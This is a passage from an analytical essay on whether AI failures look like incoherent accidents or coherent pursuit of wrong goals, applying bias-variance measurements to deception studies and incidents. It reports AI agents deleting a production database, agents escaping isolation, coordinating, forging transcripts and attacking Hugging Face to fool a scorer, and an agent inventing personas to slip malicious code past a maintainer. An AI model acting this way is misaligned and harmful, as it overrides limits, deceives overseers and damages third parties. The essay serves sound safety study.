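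A commenter who defended the paper thought the critic had overlooked that the networks seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. This order matters because the classic worry is that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its goals do. Such an AI would fail competently, and therefore consistently, so inconsistent failures count somewhat against the worry. The reasoning is sound, but the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong target, because every training example had the same target. A more informative experiment would use training examples that fit two targets equally well, then check which one the larger networks pursued in situations where the two differed. Even this commenter described the results as "extremely weak evidence" that highly capable AI will tend towards confusion instead of scheming.

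The benchmark results have the same limitation. When models fail science questions or software repairs, it is mostly because they cannot reliably do those tasks. The worry about misaligned goals is about what a model will do when it can do either the right thing or the wrong one.

Sohl-Dickstein's broader defence rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its prediction error, which often held from toy systems up to the most capable models. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expects measured relationships between the parts of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. This argument would be strong if the kind of error stayed the same as systems became more capable. But the tests measured almost entirely errors of ability, and a trend in those can't be extrapolated to errors of motive.

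He also predicted that smarter models' errors will be more incoherent, because those models will take on longer tasks and errors on longer tasks tend to be more incoherent. But the finding about length comes from comparing longer and shorter runs of the same model. A later model might do the same job in fewer steps, or recover from mistakes that would have derailed the earlier one, so we can't simply predict its errors from the earlier model's results.

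### The "measure zero" argument

Hägele and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, which means that a rule takes it from each state to the next. Each fragment of text it writes becomes part of the state from which it writes the next one. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps all work towards lowering one fixed quantity. They wrote that optimisers are "measure zero" among dynamical systems, which means that a dynamical system picked at random has zero probability of being an optimiser, just as a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting an infinitely thin line.

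The critic gave the rebuttal to a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which answered that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train systems towards the behaviour they want rather than drawing them at random. Sohl-Dickstein called this answer correct "and the point", since developers have to work hard to get nearly every interesting property.

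With that concession, the argument gives no reason to expect one kind of failure over the other. Systems that steadily pursue the intended goal are just as rare as systems that steadily pursue the wrong one, and developers are working hard to build the first kind. The argument also applies only to perfect optimisers. Near-perfect ones are like a narrow strip around the line on the dartboard, which has some area and so can be hit. As Grace's point about pseudo-agents implies, a system can be dangerous without being perfectly consistent.

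### Training for long, organised work

Developers are already making the effort that Sohl-Dickstein described. The critic noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods, which is close to what "coherent optimiser" means. Several commenters agreed, and one remarked that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to pursue long projects coherently to do anything useful.

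Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies work very hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. He accepts that smarter models will get better at pursuing a target, but asks what it will look like when they fail to pursue the right one.

Training that reduces total error can change the mix of errors, even though he is right that nobody trains for a particular mix. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any slip ruins it. If the chance of a slip is 1% per step, the agent finishes about 37% of its jobs. To finish 90%, it needs a chance of about 0.1%. Training for long jobs must therefore remove many random slips. It should also remove consistent errors that the automatic score detects, because these lower the agent's reward, perhaps on every run. But consistent errors that the score misses don't lower the reward, so training could produce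 a system with few slips and an intact wrong goal. This is an argument about incentives, and the published tests neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### A harmful act in one run out of a hundred

Sohl-Dickstein answered the critic's complaint about deceptive schemers by writing that they map "cleanly onto bias-dominated failures". A short calculation, which neither he nor the critic made, shows when this is true.

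Take a task with one right answer, and a model that makes one specific harmful choice with probability p and is otherwise right. Its average answer puts a weight of p on the harmful option and 1 − p on the right one. Using squared error as before:

- error = 2p
- bias² = 2p²
- variance = 2p(1 − p)
- error incoherence = 1 − p

If the model makes the harmful choice on every run, its error incoherence is 0, as Sohl-Dickstein's claim requires. But if it deliberately makes that choice on only 1% of runs, the score is 0.99, which taken at face value would mean that its failures were almost purely random.

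The logarithmic measure behind the paper's main multiple-choice results can give more extreme values. If a model gives all-or-nothing answers and makes the harmful choice in 40% of runs, its error incoherence is above 0.999. This calculation includes the tiny probability that the researchers added to every option to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The leading commercial models stated probabilities instead of giving all-or-nothing answers, so most of their results are not like this.

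A schemer's score therefore depends on whether its trigger recurs when a task is rerun. For example, two models might each face 100 tasks and do harm in 1% of all runs. The first does harm in every run of one task, whose instructions contain its trigger, and never on the others. Its error incoherence is 0. The second does harm at random in 1% of the runs of each task, perhaps because an unpredictable saboteur is harder to catch. Its error incoherence is 0.99. A model triggered by something that changes between reruns, such as the date, could also get a high score. A schemer that behaves perfectly throughout the test contributes no error.

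The score is also poor at distinguishing a single purpose from many different accidents when failures are rare. A model that errs in 1% of runs, always by committing the same harmful act, scores 0.990. If it spreads the same number of errors evenly over three different wrong acts, it scores 0.993, and spreading them over more acts would never raise the score above 0.995. The hot mess theory is about whether the wrong acts resemble each other, but at this error rate that changes the score by at most 0.005. Althoubi's method, which compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, would separate these cases much better.

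Tests of deception suggest that both high and low values of p occur. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) had four models play games against other models. In one game, all four chose deception over confession every time, without being told to scheme. An error like that would be pure bias, which supports Sohl-Dickstein. But the study was small and used older models, and a game with a choice between deceiving and confessing is unlike most work.

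*LH-Deception* (2025) followed models through long series of interactions and found sporadic deception in Claude Sonnet 4, at an average rate of 0.214 over 20 runs. If this were the chance of one specific deceptive act on a single repeated task, the error incoherence would be about 0.79. But the interactions differed, so the model may have deceived reliably in some situations and never in others.

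The same problem affects *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tested seven models on software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived users in 3.33% of the cases where it had to handle conflicting requirements. It might deceive every time on one task in thirty and never on the rest, which would give an incoherence score of 0, or it might deceive once in thirty runs on every task, which would give a score of about 0.97. Telling these apart would require repeated runs of the same tasks.

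Measuring how often a model behaves badly doesn't show that it has a stable goal either. Graham and colleagues tested models deliberately made misaligned by training on narrow sets of bad examples. When they asked one, which had learned to write insecure code, who it was 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original model took the same position every time. Asked about unintended goals, the altered model once claimed to seek maximum power and another time said it wanted to make the world a better place. Some of this inconsistency may be due to damage from the training, since the model had also become worse at arithmetic. But someone who only counted its misaligned answers might have concluded that it had a stable bad goal.

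So Sohl-Dickstein's claim holds for a schemer that acts whenever a tested task comes up, but not for one that acts rarely, unpredictably or only outside the test. The calculation shows that "no stable goal" doesn't follow from "mostly variance". It does less to weaken the finding that long runs had more incoherent errors. Accuracy was nearly the same in the long and short runs of each question, so a lower error rate cannot explain the difference.

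### Two sources of bias

The authors did not conclude that developers can forget about wrong goals. In the paper they divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + reward misspecification

The first part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The second, misspecification, is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The researchers thought that their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification, since everybody wants a correct answer to a science question. They worry that misspecification will come to account for most of the error where the training objective is poor, because more capable models should have less variance and follow their training objective more closely, but greater capability doesn't correct the objective.

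The power plant from the first section can illustrate this with invented numbers. The owner wants an average output of 80 units, which leaves time for maintenance, but the reward keeps rising until output reaches 100. Misspecification is therefore always 20. A weak model averages 85 units because it isn't very good at earning the reward, so it departs from the training objective by −15, and its total bias is 5. Better models get closer to 100:

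| Model | Average output | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 85 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 0.80 |
| Stronger | 97 | 289 | 16 | 305 | 0.05 |
| Very strong | 100 | 400 | 1 | 401 | 0.002 |

As the model improves at what it was trained to do, it gets further from what the owner wants, and its errors become almost perfectly coherent. More capability can therefore make failures more coherent when the reward is badly chosen.

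This is why Hägele and colleagues say that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. If capable AI is unlikely to pursue goals that nobody trained into it, then goals that developers trained into it by mistake make up more of the remaining danger. They contrast this with research that focuses mainly on aligning and constraining a perfect optimiser. Their claim is about relative importance, and it is a little hard to reconcile with the industrial accidents, because an agent that has learned to exploit its reward may well be coherently pursuing a misaligned goal.

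The recommendation relies only partly on the disputed claim about scale, which was the critic's reason for dismissing it. A bad reward is dangerous whatever the evidence about variance, as the table shows, and work on reward hacking would make sense even if the hot mess theory were false. The recommendation is weaker where it downgrades other wrong goals. Sohl-Dickstein argued that as training drives a model's error to zero, the model also becomes perfectly aligned with the training goal. This holds for the situations that training covers. But two different goals can call for the same behaviour in all of those situations and different behaviour afterwards, and a deceptive model that performed flawlessly in training would show no departure from the objective while training lasted. The tests don't measure how often that happens.

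### Consistent drift

Kinne (2026), writing outside the LessWrong discussion, argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model can also fail without pursuing a wrong goal or being a hot mess. In what Kinne calls "epistemic drift", a model stays internally consistent and passes its standard checks while its outputs gradually move away from the truth in one direction. For example, a hospital's model might keep recommending a dose that was right when the hospital approved it, long after the evidence had changed.

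Kinne objects that the measurements compare a model's answers with benchmark labels, which may not match reality in open-ended and changing conditions. The paper itself says that its method needs well-defined targets. Kinne also claims that the method cannot detect drift, but it can if someone keeps the answer key up to date. The outdated dose then counts as bias, because it is wrong in the same way on every run. If nobody updates the key, the model appears to make no error. The objection is therefore stronger against the usual interpretation of the result than against the calculation. It gives another reason not to equate bias with misaligned goals, since a model can be consistently wrong because the world has changed.

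Kinne's evidence that drift is already a problem is weaker. She cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and that a disproportionate share of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Early recalls of untested devices suggest that many were faulty from the start, which is a different problem from gradual drift. Kinne also has a commercial interest, because she founded a company with a patent-pending method for detecting epistemic drift. But organisations that approve a model once and then accept updates to it do run the risk she describes. Hägele and his co-authors kept each model's weights fixed while they sampled its answers, so their tests could not have shown how its errors change from one update to the next.

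## Which kind of failure do recorded incidents show?

Benchmarks mostly record errors of ability, so incidents in which AI systems did harm without being asked to are also an important source of evidence. Four questions help to classify these incidents. Did the actions serve an identifiable goal? Did many runs or instances do the same thing? Did the system conceal anything? Could people undo the harm?

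### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first-hand account is a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, which LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue* quotes. Crane wrote that the agent deleted the database and its backups "in a single API call to Railway, our infrastructure provider", and that this took nine seconds. (An API call is a request from one program to another.)

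The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, records that the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent encountered mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that also held the live data. It used an access token it had found, which gave it more access than the company had realised.

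The agent deleted the database to clear a fault, and nothing suggests it had a larger goal. It hid nothing. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that customers lost access to reservations and records and that the disruption lasted over 30 hours. People could undo most of the harm, but only because Railway, the provider, was able to recover the data.

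Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the task, so we can't tell how often the agent would delete the volume. The deletion was an erratic slip if it would happen once in a hundred attempts, but if it would happen nearly every time, the agent had a stable false belief about what the volume contained and its error was mostly bias.

The agent's own explanation doesn't settle this, although it sounds like a confession of incoherence. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* relays Crane's account that the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had not understood the command. The agent wrote this after the event, and a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without having any record of what caused it. The Verge also advised readers to treat the agent's version with caution.

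### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The benchmark it used, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and tells it to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

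Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

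Most of the agents that looked for help had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow the break-in. Within hours they worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. They organised their whole campaign, including the attack on Hugging Face, to fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

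The investigators judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records (an agent could have several motives). The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on stolen answers, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", though in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score. The investigators' account seems more convincing because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

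The agents divided the work among themselves. One with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. It directed them towards replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the transcripts, or tampering with the grading. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and many specialised in one part of it. The agents also developed rules for vetoing each other's plans and, after an accidental impersonation, a way of signing messages.

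Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others learn about the scorer. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to run such an experiment. It concluded "Sacrifice rational," noting that its own prospects were probably poor already.

The agents' organisation had obvious weaknesses. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Several set off false alarms and had to apologise. Others confidently predicted from very little data when their machines would next reset, and were wrong. During the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

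Many instances clearly did the same thing. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack joined in. However, their runs were not independent, because the agents read each other's messages and may have taken some of them as instructions. Better evidence of a shared tendency came after OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, which erased an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted its experiments the next day, and by the end of July 8 new agents had set up two more boards. The agent that started the second didn't know about the first. This was almost a natural rerun, so it suggests that the tendency was in the model's weights. That would make sense, because OpenAI had trained the research model while earlier boards existed.

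Some agents were also deceptive, though in limited ways. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained forged results. The forgeries investigators found were small tests. Agents that explained their interest in altering transcripts were trying to fool the scorer, and they discussed this openly in their reasoning. Agents seldom tried to hide their actions from people, although one gave a malicious code change at Hugging Face a misleadingly dull description. This deception does not meet the earlier definition of strategic concealment, which requires an agent to behave well under observation so that it can pursue another goal later.

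The agents also understood the rules. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

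The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, and OpenAI later rebuilt its own compromised systems and shut down the research model. Companies can replace passwords and servers, but they can't be sure of retrieving copied data. OpenAI also missed an early chance to intervene in June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

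### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had seven models try to break into simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs, and deliberately left internet access on. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

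Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did all this to complete the task it had been set.

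This deception was aimed at people, unlike most of the deception in the Hugging Face incident. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. But AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The maintainer was in just as much danger either way, but if the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive people.

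The agents also made ordinary mistakes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because its searches turned up coincidental matches. An agent can pursue a goal in an organised way and still harm people through a careless error.

AISI's count can be roughly compared with the bias and variance measurements. Of the ten unsanctioned runs, one was by GPT-5.6 Sol and nine were by Mythos 5, or about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If we treat every unsanctioned run as the same harmful act, that rate gives an error incoherence of about 0.79, even though the agent in the worst run worked persistently towards one end. The figure is only illustrative, because the runs used two different networks and were not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for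 reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The human maintainer rejected the malicious code. A member of the public was suspicious of another piece of code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) added that Mythos 5 did not solve its task in any of the runs with unsanctioned behaviour. AISI nevertheless warned that the margin for avoiding harm was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

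### Is this a third pattern?

The PocketOS deletion looks like an incoherent failure, though the doubt about reruns still applies. The agents in the July incidents were too organised to fit that description, but they showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own. They pursued a task people had given them, by means those people had forbidden or never imagined. This could be called a third pattern, but under the definitions used here it is better seen as a special form of coherent misaligned pursuit, in which the unintended goal comes from an assigned task and may end with it.

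The agents' goal can be called intended or unintended, depending on how one describes it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, says the agents acted "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". Both descriptions are reasonable. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit a particular weakness, and the agents were trying to pass. When a task can be solved properly, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour. When it can't, an honest agent has to report failure, and only an agent whose goal is to pass has a reason to continue.

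There is good evidence that unsolved tasks drove the behaviour. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If the agents had wanted access to other companies' computers for its own sake, agents with solvable tasks would have had the same motive. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board. But that would also suggest that the agents stopped when they finished their task.

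Impossible tasks explain only part of the unsanctioned action in AISI's runs. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. In others, the agent took unsanctioned action even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Some agents' restraint also fits a limited goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines but held back for ethical reasons, though it kept using stolen credentials.

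Other evidence weakens the claim that the goal ended with the task. Agents passed their notes to successors, and some helped others to their own disadvantage, which pursuing their own scores can't explain. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same server software. The project thus outlasted many of the agents that worked on it, though no single agent needed a long-term goal.

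The agents also sought a lot of power just to pass a test. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators had classified, 66 showed an interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. This fits the classic argument's claim that control helps with almost any goal. An agent can have a reason to seize resources without having a lasting goal, but a lasting goal would also give it a reason to keep them.

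### Reward hacking or growing coherence?

The incidents can be read as supporting the concern about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues recommended worrying relatively more about it, and OpenAI explains the attack in these terms. The company reviewed its training records and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but the interface provided no way to do so. It took administrator control of its machine to change the time, and it also received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

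On this reading, the models did roughly what their training had taught them to do. Their failure would be bias that comes from reward misspecification, and no new goal is needed to explain it. The evidence is plausible but incomplete. It comes from OpenAI's own review after the incident, and a rise in cheating during training does not prove that the rewarded cases caused the attack in July.

The other reading is that the incidents show coherence growing. The agents kept up a complicated project for days, and AISI remarked that the kind of goal-directed deception it saw had been largely theoretical until recently. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it allowed them to work. One would not expect this if more reasoning mainly made agents behave less consistently.

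This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that errors were more incoherent in longer runs, since the benchmarks also counted ordinary mistakes. But it shows how one type of failure could become less incoherent as runs get longer. If 1% of short runs and 10% of long runs end in the same forbidden act, and the rest go well, error incoherence is 0.99 for the short runs and 0.90 for the long ones.

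The incidents don't provide enough evidence for the word "growing", because nobody gave a series of older and newer models the same opportunity to misbehave. In AISI's tests, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. This suggests large differences between models, but doesn't establish a trend. OpenAI had also trained its research model specifically for persistence and collaboration, so the model's behaviour may not be typical of others with similar abilities.

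The two readings are compatible, since reward hacking may explain where the goal came from and coherence may explain how far the agents could pursue it. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested something similar, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. One of the investigators wrote the post in a personal capacity and called the incident "a major warning shot".

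Part of Sohl-Dickstein's claim still holds, because the July incidents do not show models consistently pursuing goals that nobody had trained into them. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers can accidentally train a model towards a bad goal, and that the resulting behaviour can be well organised.

### What incident reports cannot show

Recorded incidents are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because many failures are never reported. If a coding agent wastes an afternoon on unrelated mistakes, its user probably won't report it publicly. An agent that successfully conceals its behaviour won't appear in the record either. AISI discovered its incident because an agent's unusual network traffic set off a security alert. OpenAI found most of the transcripts for the outside investigators by searching for signs that agents had used the message board, so the collection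 can't be used to estimate how many agents faced an impossible task and honestly gave up.

Most reports also omit the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The accounts of the PocketOS deletion don't give the number of similar jobs that coding agents completed safely. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents but withheld the exact number. If there were at least 10,000, no more than about 12% used the main message board. AISI's report is valuable partly because it gives the total number of runs and the number for each of the two models involved.

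Both July incidents happened in tests for which the testers had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, so that the tests would reveal what the models could do. After the attack, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but warned that harm could come from capable agents that developers use internally or give to people with privileged access. The PocketOS deletion, in contrast, happened in ordinary commercial use. The three incidents therefore can't show whether organised misconduct or destructive error is more common under the same conditions.

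The reasoning that agents wrote as they worked is better evidence of their aims than explanations they produced later, but it can be hard to analyse reliably. The Hugging Face transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's disguised code change was malicious and deceptive. They saw no specific case of the model lying, but said they might have missed one.

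OpenAI also controlled much of the outside inquiry. It set the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the investigators had examined only a narrow period. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official accident investigators. Wijk and colleagues, however, said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had given them more data when they asked.

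According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed that such inquiries also establish whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. This investigation covered neither question. Answering them would probably require new experiments with the research model, but OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack, and the investigators could not run it.

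## How far do incoherent AI failures resemble industrial accidents?

People who compare erratic AI failures to industrial accidents mean that nobody intends the harm, it arises from ordinary work, and no opponent is adapting to the defences. If they are right, AI developers can borrow methods from the engineers who make chemical plants and airliners safer. Hägele and colleagues suggest something similar in their ethics statement, which recommends focusing more on preventing unpredictable accidents instead of defending only against coherent malicious behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein also thought incoherence was less likely to surprise people. He wrote that a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the error mattered, but incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development.

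### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little slack to absorb a failure. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine unpredictably and spread before operators work out what is happening.

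Perrow thought that safeguards could make this worse, because each one adds parts that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a backup O-ring seal. Confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

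Leveson and her co-authors agree that complexity and coupling increase risk, but they think Perrow was too pessimistic. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing at the safe end of his chart, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. His categories fit poorly partly because he classified whole industries, when engineers can design one plant to be much more loosely coupled than another. Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

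Engineers can also often remove a hazard altogether, which is better than adding safeguards. *System safety* (2018), a blog post that discusses Leveson's work, gives the example of storing radioactive solutions in containers that cannot be placed close enough together to start a chain reaction. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this engineering tradition.

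### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, and looked for what these had in common. They emphasised technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to problems. In their view, safety depends on front-line workers who know the technology in detail and may have to get around a foolish rule in a crisis.

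Their examples don't refute Perrow, however, because the systems they studied had a lot of slack. The designers of air traffic control divided the sky into sectors, limited the interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime could delay flights in bad weather without major consequences. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini, who wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". A system that its operators understand this well is not interactively complex in Perrow's sense.

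The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because both give reasons to expect fewer accidents where operators understand a system well and have time to correct mistakes. The useful question about AI is whether a particular deployment meets those conditions.

### Agents with access to live systems

The PocketOS deletion is a good test because a company had given an AI agent an ordinary job on its software. It is the kind of accident that Perrow's theory would predict. The system had hidden connections, through a shared storage volume and an overly powerful access token, and it was tightly coupled, since a single command took effect before anyone could object.

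A high-reliability researcher might reply that a careful company would have known what every access token could do and would have required the agent to stop when its credentials didn't match. That is good advice, but it is hard to follow in full with AI agents. Nobody comes close to fully knowing how a large language model will behave in a new situation, and a process can't stay stable for long if the supplier keeps replacing the model. High-reliability researchers' trust in front-line workers is also a problem, because the front-line worker may now be the agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made the situation more dangerous when they improvised around their rules.

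Adding backups, the usual remedy for industrial accidents, works for some AI errors but not others. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. So extra copies of a model can cancel out independent errors, but they don't correct an error that all the copies share. The researchers also note that averaging is impractical for a series of real-world actions, because a system usually can't go back and start again. An operator could have several copies vote before an irreversible step, but this would lose some of the speed that makes the agent attractive.

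Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. These applications are opaque, they often act too quickly for a person to intervene, and monitoring software adds more parts that can fail unnoticed. Operators may also trust automated safeguards too much, or fail to recognise a near miss because they don't know what one would look like. Maas thought the danger was greatest in competitive settings such as war, where opposing systems might escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

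Maas argues by analogy and gives no accident rates for AI. Maas also risks repeating Perrow's mistake of judging a whole technology at once, but partly avoids it by allowing for exceptions. For example, a biased algorithm that informs prison sentences can do serious harm, but the courts act on its output slowly enough that people have some chance to spot errors. Maas also recommends making AI systems less tightly coupled or less opaque where possible, and deploying varied designs so that they don't all fail together.

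*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies similar risk factors and adds distracted users and the use of one model in many places. In one of its invented cases, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and an electricity company's software responds by shutting down several power plants. The company then improves the software's error checking. During a long heat wave, the new version pushes dozens of turbines past their physical limits in pursuit of high prices, causing another blackout.

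Arnold and Toner call both cases accidents, but in the second, the software coherently pursued a misaligned goal. It steadily sought profit, and its designers had neglected to make it account for wear on the equipment. An AI failure is an accident if no person intended the harm, so it can be an accident even when the system's behaviour served a stable goal and was therefore not incoherent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

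On 1 August 2012, a software error at the US trading firm Knight Capital caused a loss of more than $460 million. The software was conventional automation, but the case shows how an industrial accident can happen at machine speed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

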